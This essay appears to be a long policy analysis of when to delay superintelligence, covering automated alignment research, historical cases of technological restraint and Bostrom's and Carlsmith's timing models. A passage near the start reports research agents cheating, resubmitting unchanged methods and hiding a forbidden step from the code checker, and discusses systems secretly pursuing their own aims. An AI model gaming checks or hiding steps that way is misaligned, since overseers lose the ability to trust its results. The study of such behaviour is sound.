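| Experiment | AI researchers | Model they tried to improve | Result |
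|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 billion parameters | 97% of the gap between teacher and student, against 23% for two people |
| August 2026, ten problems separately | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score |
| August 2026, ten problems together | Claude Sonnet 5 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% of the gap to a perfect score, against 72% for the released version |

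Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and paid them $150 an hour for up to eight hours. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best AI method did better than the best human one. But luck inflates the AI result, which is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people had one attempt each and couldn't revise it. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the computing power for training the small models.

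None of these experiments used the strongest existing model. By August Anthropic had already released Fable 5, which was more capable than Opus 4.8, and in the last experiment a weaker model improved a stronger one. A pause in 2023 would have delayed this kind of research by delaying the agents that do it, but by August 2026 those agents were already available, so a pause then would have given them longer to work before the next generation arrived. Stronger agents would probably do better research, but their arrival would also bring the dangerous systems closer.

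### Whether people can trust the results

Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks can measure, and they say their results don't cover alignment as a whole. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. The team excluded these runs, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

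Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry more about research that no benchmark can score. Before releasing a new system, a developer has to judge how likely the system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't test this directly by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to decide how much weight to give indirect signs. People are often wrong about such questions. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

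Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that three safety checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the same AI model designed all three and they share a blind spot, they could all miss it 10% of the time. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but in alignment the developer might release a dangerous system first.

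Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more hopeful. Transformer reports that he doesn't think people are ready to align AI smarter than themselves. He thinks a much easier goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Bowkis and colleagues would ask how anyone could tell that such a model deserved the trust. Making the model more capable won't show that it does, and may make the research harder to check.

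People still seem to matter most in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create benchmarks, found that humans play a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas and that current agents can't reliably locate cheating. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks.

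### When safety work speeds up development

Many safety methods also make AI more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. By 2023, people were debating whether this counted as safety research. Anthropic argued that it did, because later safety methods built on it and because a model that is more honest and easier to correct can help with alignment research.

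Both sides of that debate can be right, because the method made models better behaved and also created a product that brought in money and competitors. Anthropic tried to limit the second effect with its own first model, Claude. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research and began to release it only when the best public models had come closer to its capabilities.

Critics doubted that such caution would last. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the 2023 statement never discussed the enormous incentives to go faster that the company, its funders and its staff would all face. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's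 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Automated research makes the problem worse, because agents that can improve a safety score can also improve a capability score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities are usually easier to measure than safety, which makes capability research easier to automate. Suppose AI makes safety research three times as fast and capability research four times as fast. Dangerous systems would then arrive in a quarter of the time, and researchers would finish only three quarters as much safety work before those systems arrived. If the two speeds were reversed, researchers would finish a third more. Research agents make the world safer in this way only if they speed up safety research more than capability research, or if developers limit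 their use for building stronger models.

### Time for human understanding

Some people think safety research is held back by a lack of human understanding, which stronger models may do little to supply. The 2025 forum post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether aligning superintelligence requires extreme philosophical competence and 10 to 30 years of serial research. Each step of serial research depends on the one before, so extra researchers, human or artificial, can't do the steps at the same time. The post also questions whether Anthropic is prepared for the possibility of having to pause for ten years or more.

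Suppose the problem needs 20 years of research, and AI can speed up half of it tenfold but can't speed up the rest. The research would then take 11 years, and Amodei's extra year or two would cover only a small part of that. For the half that AI can't speed up, an early pause would help as much as a late one, because the thinking doesn't depend on which models are available.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the safety research. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Barnett and Scher think reaching justified confidence might take decades of dedicated research.

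The history of their own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how hard it is to make progress without strong models to study. Founded in 2000, long before such models existed, it initially worked on technical safety research and on building up the field. From 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, and it still regards the central problem as unsolved. Very few people worked on alignment for most of that time, so a larger effort might have done better. But the institute's experience gives little reason to expect that time alone would be enough.

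Carlsmith rejects the idea that the safety community should all but give up technical research to campaign for restraint. He thinks it is well worth trying to make automated alignment researchers safe, even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult. A pause that only stopped developers from training stronger models would allow this work and leave the philosophers just as much time, whereas a ban on all work with strong models would prevent it.

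## What did earlier cases of technological restraint cost?

AI developers have mostly held models back for months rather than years, so the long-term costs of restraint haven't had time to appear. Restraint has a longer record in other technologies. The United States chose to pursue the hydrogen bomb, but gave up biological weapons twenty years later, in 1969. Biologists briefly stopped some genetic engineering in the 1970s, and Japan shut its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

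### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to make biological weapons but continue defensive research. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then helped write the final text.

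At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly decided to build a much larger weapons programme of their own. It would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to an army than natural strains. The programme violated the treaty until President Yeltsin ended it in 1992.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of the Soviet programme to about 1928, well before the American one. Zilinskas considers three main influences on the decision to expand it: the threats that Soviet leaders thought they faced, the way the state chose its weapons, and the poor condition of Soviet biology. Soviet biologists had fallen behind, and they could get genetic engineering accepted by promising new weapons. Only the first influence has much to do with what the United States was doing, so the expansion is a less clear case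 of displacement than it first appears.

Soviet leaders were also badly misinformed about American restraint, partly because American intelligence spread false stories that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a long history, conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing the same. The two historians call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, but say only that it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed.

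The evidence about motives is thin because the Soviet documents are still secret and the former employees who have talked about the programme did not have the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. Some Soviet leaders may also have seen an opportunity for the Soviet Union to be the only country with such weapons.

Keeping the American programme would probably not have stopped the Soviet one from expanding. The two programmes had coexisted for about 25 years, and the American one had not persuaded the Soviets to stop. If a rumour of American weapons encouraged them to make more anthrax, real weapons would presumably have done so too. A better argument for continuing is that a country that makes such weapons knows more about what its enemies could make. The United States didn't realise how large the Soviet programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to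 Britain in 1989. But inspections would have been a more direct way to find out, and the treaty didn't provide for any.

The United States gave up very little of military value when it renounced germ weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The worst known harm from the Soviet programme was to Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

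AI companies can't expect to give up so little by holding back, because the abilities they withhold are worth a lot of money and are often useful for defence. The problem of disbelief is more relevant to them. If rivals suspect that a company withholding a model is using a stronger one internally, they will compete as hard as if it had withheld nothing.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, had to advise the US government on whether to respond with an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

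All eight committee members who attended advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six thought that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Their proposal was close to what people now call a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that applies only if rivals hold back or are far behind. The majority argued that even if the Soviets built the bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

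Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a full hydrogen bomb.

In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice, and concluded that waiting would have been safe. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 largely to work on the hydrogen bomb, so he had no obvious bias against it. He argued that the Soviet test of 1953 would have alerted the Americans in time to catch up. Even in the worst plausible case, they would have been behind only briefly, and their atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime.

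The Americans took 33 months to go from Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb to their first test. If they had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and worked at the same pace, they would have tested a device around May 1956, about six months after the Soviets tested a comparable one in November 1955. They might have been quicker, because they spent the first year or so on a design that didn't work and needed only 20 months once they had the right idea in March 1951. But their first device was the size of a small building, and they took another 16 months to test a design that could be made into a practical bomb. In usable weapons, they could have been almost two years behind.

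Two years would have been uncomfortable, but York's point about the atomic arsenal still applies. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200. The Americans had also tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have changed nothing in Moscow. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and were determined to have it. He believed they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on. Sakharov was then a young scientist and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. But he had joined the work in 1948, well before Truman's announcement, which is good evidence that the Soviets did not need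 an American programme to start theirs.

York and Sakharov can both be right, because York asked whether the United States could safely wait alone, and Sakharov asked whether the Soviets would have waited too. If so, following the committee's advice would have delayed the first hydrogen bomb by up to three years without preventing it. Nobody can know whether that delay would have mattered, but Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors might have been easier to negotiate with.

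This case offers some encouragement to a country considering restraint in AI, because the risk of holding back can be tolerable even if the rival never reciprocates. But York's argument relied on two things that AI developers mostly lack. American aircraft could detect a Soviet test from radioactive dust in the air, whereas a rival can train a powerful model without anyone outside noticing. The United States also had another weapon that could do much the same job. And unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system might help its owner build the next one faster, in which case a short lag could grow and would be more dangerous.

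### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape with new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from cancer-causing viruses. The request applied only to specific experiments, so most other genetic research could continue.

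Scientists generally seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures that matched the risk, but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976, and began to relax them a few years later as the feared accidents did not happen.

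Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the pause did. The first important medical product was human insulin, which bacteria produced in 1978 and American patients could get from 1982. Even if the pause delayed it by the full seven months, the harm was probably small, because diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

The guidelines lasted longer and caused more trouble. They required a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria to use a laboratory with the strictest containment. In 1978 the team took its work to Porton Down, a British centre that had once developed germ weapons, but its samples turned out to be contaminated. Genentech, a young company, succeeded first by using chemically synthesized DNA, which those restrictions didn't cover. So the rules delayed one competitor but may not have delayed the insulin. They also gave an advantage to a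 method they didn't cover, and rules for AI might do the same if they restricted large training runs but not other ways of improving a model.

The pause that American biologists requested could not bind people who worked in secret. The Soviet weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering in the same years, and the request was very unlikely to stop it.

Grace includes the episode in a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. It is an attractive model for AI because the scientists knew which experiments worried them and what they had to produce before they could resume, and they finished quickly, whereas the pause in gain-of-function research lasted three years. But the field was small, governments provided most of its money, and it had nothing to sell yet. An AI company that stops must answer to customers and investors. A short list of forbidden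 experiments is also much harder to write if the danger comes from a model's general ability.

### Japan's nuclear plants

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and several reactors melted down. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced it mainly by burning imported fuel, which was more expensive.

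Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because of higher electricity prices in Japan. Price increases varied because some regions had relied on nuclear power for 44% of their electricity and others for none. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% around Tokyo but only 14% in Okinawa. The government regulated prices, so these increases were unlikely to be responses to local demand, and regions could be compared almost as if the increases had been assigned at random.

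The team collected monthly figures for 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. It first checked how households responded to the price rises, controlling for the season and for other differences between cities and years. Households used less electricity one or two months after prices rose, and cut back most in winter. Most homes in Japan outside the north use electricity for heating, so some people were presumably colder.

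High electricity prices made very cold days deadlier, but not hot ones, according to estimates of how death rates changed with temperature. The high prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, in one projection, radiation from Fukushima eventually causes 130 deaths.

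*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the study, said that the decision to stop nuclear production "caused more harm than good", a phrase the later version drops. The 2019 version also counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. Adding these to the 130 brings the accident's toll to 1,362, slightly more than the deaths in the 21 cities. So the claim that high prices killed more people than the accident depends on the rest of the country resembling those cities.

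It is also the wrong comparison for judging the closures, because shutting reactors in 2012 could prevent deaths only from future accidents, not from the one in 2011. On the national estimate, higher electricity prices caused about 1,140 deaths a year. To prevent that many, the closures would have had to avert an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months, and nobody thinks Japan's reactors were that dangerous. But a much worse accident was possible, and deaths aren't the only harm. Fukushima also forced well over 100,000 people from their homes.

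The price rise was due partly to high world oil prices, not only to a choice to be cautious. *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* explains that the plants shut down for mandatory inspections and then had to meet new safety standards, and only five reactors were running in February 2018. Some of those checks would have been sensible under almost any policy. The cost of excessive caution is therefore only the cost of keeping reactors closed after they could have restarted safely, not the cost of the whole shutdown.

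Higher prices may explain only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use, according to *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023). The government also ran large campaigns asking people to save electricity, and advised them to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. The paper compares regions with different official saving targets and estimates that the campaigns caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly among older people, with the added risk especially high in summer. On days with an average temperature above 30°C, the campaigns increased ambulance calls for heatstroke by 49%.

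Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues found the opposite for summer in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*. They expected more deaths from heat in the places that saved the most electricity, but found fewer.

| Study | What it compared | Season of the main effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neidell and colleagues | Cities with different price rises, 2007–2014 | Winter | At least 1,280 extra deaths over four years in 21 cities |
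| He and Tanaka | Regions with different saving targets, 2008–2015 | Summer | About 7,710 extra deaths a year nationwide |
| Kim and colleagues | Prefectures before and after the earthquake, 2008–2012 | Summer (the only season studied) | Heat-related deaths 5–9% lower where electricity use fell most |

The two summer results are hard to reconcile. People may have taken more care in the heat after 2011 for reasons unrelated to the electricity shortage, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the effect to the shortage. But Kim and colleagues also analyzed Tokyo day by day and found that larger electricity savings made no significant difference to heat deaths there. Their study doesn't test the winter result, which rests mainly on work by Neidell's team. The closures probably caused deaths, but the number could be anywhere from hundreds to thousands a year.

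If the estimates are right, the government could have prevented most of these deaths without restarting any reactors. It could have subsidised heating for old people and told them to keep their air conditioners on. The harm from restraint depended heavily on how the country distributed the shortage.

Japan also took away something people already relied on to stay alive. A developer that withholds a new model leaves its users with everything they had before. The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 was a closer parallel, but users still had older models. If hospitals or power grids come to depend on a particular AI system, switching it off could do as much harm as closing a power station, and the victims could be just as hard to identify.

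### How often does restraint hold?

People have held back many other technologies. Grace's list includes human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos, which hardly any country has pursued even though no global agreement enforces a ban. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. These cases are evidence against the argument that someone else will always build what a careful actor refuses to build.

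States have also held back military technologies. They have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, proposed one about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built.

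These examples show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Weapons that exist are well known, while a project cancelled at the planning stage may survive only in archived records. Suppose people considered 100 dangerous but tempting technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the abandoned ones, restraint will seem to have succeeded in 10 cases out of 70, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%.

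Other errors make restraint look *more* common than it was. If 20 of the 40 abandoned technologies would never have worked, giving them up took no self-control, and restraint succeeded in only 20 of the remaining 80 cases. The radiological weapons may belong in this group, since it isn't clear that armies had much use for them. Grace has the same doubt about biological and chemical weapons. Secret violations also inflate the count. For many years, anyone who trusted the treaty could have wrongly listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up germ warfare.

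The costs are even harder to count than the cases. Economists could estimate deaths from Japan's nuclear plant closures because the plants had existed and regions lost different amounts of power at different times. There is no such comparison for a medicine that nobody discovered. The best measurements therefore come from cases where people withdrew a working technology. The costs of never developing one are mostly guesswork and could be close to zero or very large.

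Technologies also arrive late when nobody is trying to stop them, which makes it harder to tell how much was lost through deliberate restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial diseases. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people usually assume. If so, rivals may be slower to replace a developer that holds back, but each year of delay can still do great harm.

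Withholding research can also alert rivals to its importance. At the start of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded American scientists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, to avoid helping Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission research had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

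AI lacks several of the features that made restraint easier in the past. The United States worked on nuclear-powered aircraft for years and then cancelled them. They would have been useless until almost everything worked, and the government was the only customer. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage of its development, and several companies and countries are building it at once. Public hostility has also helped stop technologies, including nuclear power in some countries. Many people want AI companies to slow down, but more than a billion people use their products.

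## How should the cost of waiting be weighed against the risk?

Economists could estimate the deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown only after they had happened, but anyone deciding whether to delay superintelligence has to compare the possible deaths in advance. Launching it too early might kill everyone, while waiting means that people it might have saved will die first of cancer, heart disease and old age.

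A precautionary rule would decide the question by setting a fixed limit on risk. The main alternative is expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results.

### The 97% threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed calculation that weighs the cost of waiting against the risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is wrong. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

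Suppose that people have an average of *L*₀ years left without superintelligence and *L*₁ years if it goes well, and that launching it kills everyone at once with probability *x*. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ years on average, and never launching gives them *L*₀. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. For *L*₁ he assumes that advanced medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives an average remaining life of about 1,400 years. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

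The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch at that risk when waiting would lower it. Bostrom makes this point in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says it could be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The threshold also depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

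### Choosing a date

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait for a safer system. Until the launch, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left. Meanwhile safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year. It follows from his formula that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

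For a risk that falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, so people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is down to 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
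| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, the research is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die during a wait that brings almost no benefit.

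These calculations treat a year of life in the distant future as worth as much as a year now. Many economists apply a discount rate, which makes benefits count for less the later they come. At 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 years now and the 1,400 years about 33. Putting those numbers into the first formula lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. Most of the 97% figure therefore comes from centuries that count for little at this rate. Discounting also lengthens some of the waits. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

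If life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, people should launch sooner. In the last example, making that life twice as good removes the 29-year wait again. This effect levels off because, once the benefit is very large, the main concern is the chance of surviving to enjoy it.

Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. This adjustment lengthens the best waits somewhat. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

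### Priority to the worse off

Waiting ten years for a safer launch is a much smaller risk for a healthy 20-year-old than for an 85-year-old, who may well die first. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore launch sooner than his other models suggest, though he doesn't calculate how much sooner.

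The answer depends on what it means to be badly off. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune and that living much longer adds little. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because an early disaster would deprive them of a full life. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would then be significantly longer.

But he rejects the view because he thinks extra years seem worth little mainly when people spend them ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence might change those conditions. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people want to go on living, but not how much weight their wishes should have against those of the young.

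### Move fast, then pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until AGI is ready and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. Like Anthropic, he expects researchers to learn most from the strongest systems, so in his model safety research advances fastest just after AGI is ready. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

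In one of these scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if the risk is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. Bostrom then also lets people speed up the arrival of AGI. In the 20% and 50% cases, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is now to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

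The best length for a pause depends heavily on how fast Bostrom assumes the risk falls at each stage. Many of the best pauses in his results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate of progress drops. He assumes that the first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half and that waiting lowers it much more slowly after that. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls at any stage, so the finding that a short pause is enough depends on a guess that the fast period is short.

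Another problem with the advice to hurry beforehand is that a race may make it harder for developers to cooperate on a pause. They would need to cooperate because, with leads of only a few months, any developer that paused alone for 1.3 years would be overtaken. Bostrom also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### The break-even rule

Carlsmith uses a test that needs fewer assumptions. By this test, delay is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls each year by more percentage points than the background risk people face that year.

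The rule follows from comparing a launch today with a launch in a year. If the risk today is *p*, launching now gives a 1 − *p* chance of survival. Anyone who waits must first survive the year's background risk, *b*, and then a launch with the lower risk *p*′. Waiting is better when (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

*p* − *p*′ > *b* × (1 − *p*′).

When *p*′ is small, this is close to *p* − *p*′ > *b*.

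The background risk depends on whose survival is at stake. For individuals, Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year, the share of the world's population that dies annually. For civilisation as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year, or about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe not caused by AI over a century.

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk and that the risk falls by a quarter each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points and the second by 3.75. For people who care about their own survival, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 points. The seventh year lowers it by 0.89 points and the eighth by 0.67, so they should wait about 7 years, which brings the risk down to 2.7%. For people who care about the survival of civilisation, the fourteenth year is still worthwhile because it lowers the risk by 0.12 points, but the fifteenth isn't,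 because it lowers it by only 0.09. They should wait about 14 years, which brings the risk down to 0.4%.

With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the wait would be only about 3 years. Carlsmith thinks that rate is much too high. Bostrom himself mentions 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, with people living another 40 years on average. But most people alive today will die late in life, so far fewer will die in the next few years than his model assumes, and Carlsmith's figure is better for short delays.

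### Slower progress and rising dangers

The speed of safety research matters a great deal, and it affects the two waits differently. These are the results for a risk that starts at 20%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait for individuals (0.75%) | Risk at launch | Wait for civilisation (0.1%) | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 1.3% | 7 years | 0.2% |
| 25% | 7 years | 2.7% | 14 years | 0.4% |
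| 10% | 10 years | 7.0% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 5% | 6 years | 14.7% | 45 years | 2.0% |
| 2% | None | 20% | 69 years | 5.0% |

The best time to launch depends on whether one cares only about people alive today or about the survival of humanity. If progress is fast, the two standards give launch dates a few years apart. If it is slow, the first standard means launching at once and accepting a 20% chance of disaster, while the second means waiting for most of a century.

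Background risk may also rise during the delay. Carlsmith thinks the danger from engineered diseases could grow significantly as AI gives more people the necessary skills. If the yearly risk to civilisation started at 0.1% and doubled every two years, the 14-year wait would shrink to 7. But weaker AI tools might help prevent pandemics or treat disease, which would make each year of waiting less dangerous. Superintelligence also might not remove all of the background risk, and only the part it would remove counts as a cost of delay.

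Delay achieves much less when the starting risk is low. If the risk from AI were only 1% and fell by a quarter each year, the first year would lower it by 0.25 percentage points. That isn't enough to justify any delay for individuals, and it justifies only about four years for civilisation. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would continue a pause at such low risk, or until somebody can prove that AI is safe, without asking how fast the risk is still falling.

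The rule covers only the next year, so it can mislead people when progress is uneven. If safety research achieves little for three years and then produces a breakthrough, people following the rule would stop waiting in the first year, even though waiting until the fourth might be well worth it.

Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He thinks it would be easy to cut the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, at least at first. That seems reasonable if the risk starts high and researchers have good ideas to try, but much less certain if the main problem is a lack of understanding, which time alone might not fix.

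### Future generations

Bostrom's waits are so short mainly because he counts only people alive today. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had instead concluded that utilitarians should try to make development as safe as possible, not as fast as possible. He held this view even though a technologically advanced civilisation could fill the reachable universe with happy lives, and each year of delay loses an enormous number of them.

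Suppose that a successful civilisation would last a billion years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, while a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction loses a hundredth of it, so avoiding that rise is worth a delay of 10 million years. This doesn't justify an endless delay, because waiting protects future generations only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than it exposes them to other catastrophes.

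Even a little concern for future generations considerably lengthens the optimal wait in Bostrom's model. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People's remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

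Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, objected that under Bostrom's standard, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the standard as a complete view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means that nobody can take the short waits as advice without first deciding how much weight to give the other parts.

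### What people want, and who benefits

People alive today also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom's paper considers concern for relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

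The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection and adds one about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, but the American poll that Roussel and colleagues cite suggests something similar. He thinks it would be indefensibly paternalistic to take a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people much longer lives.

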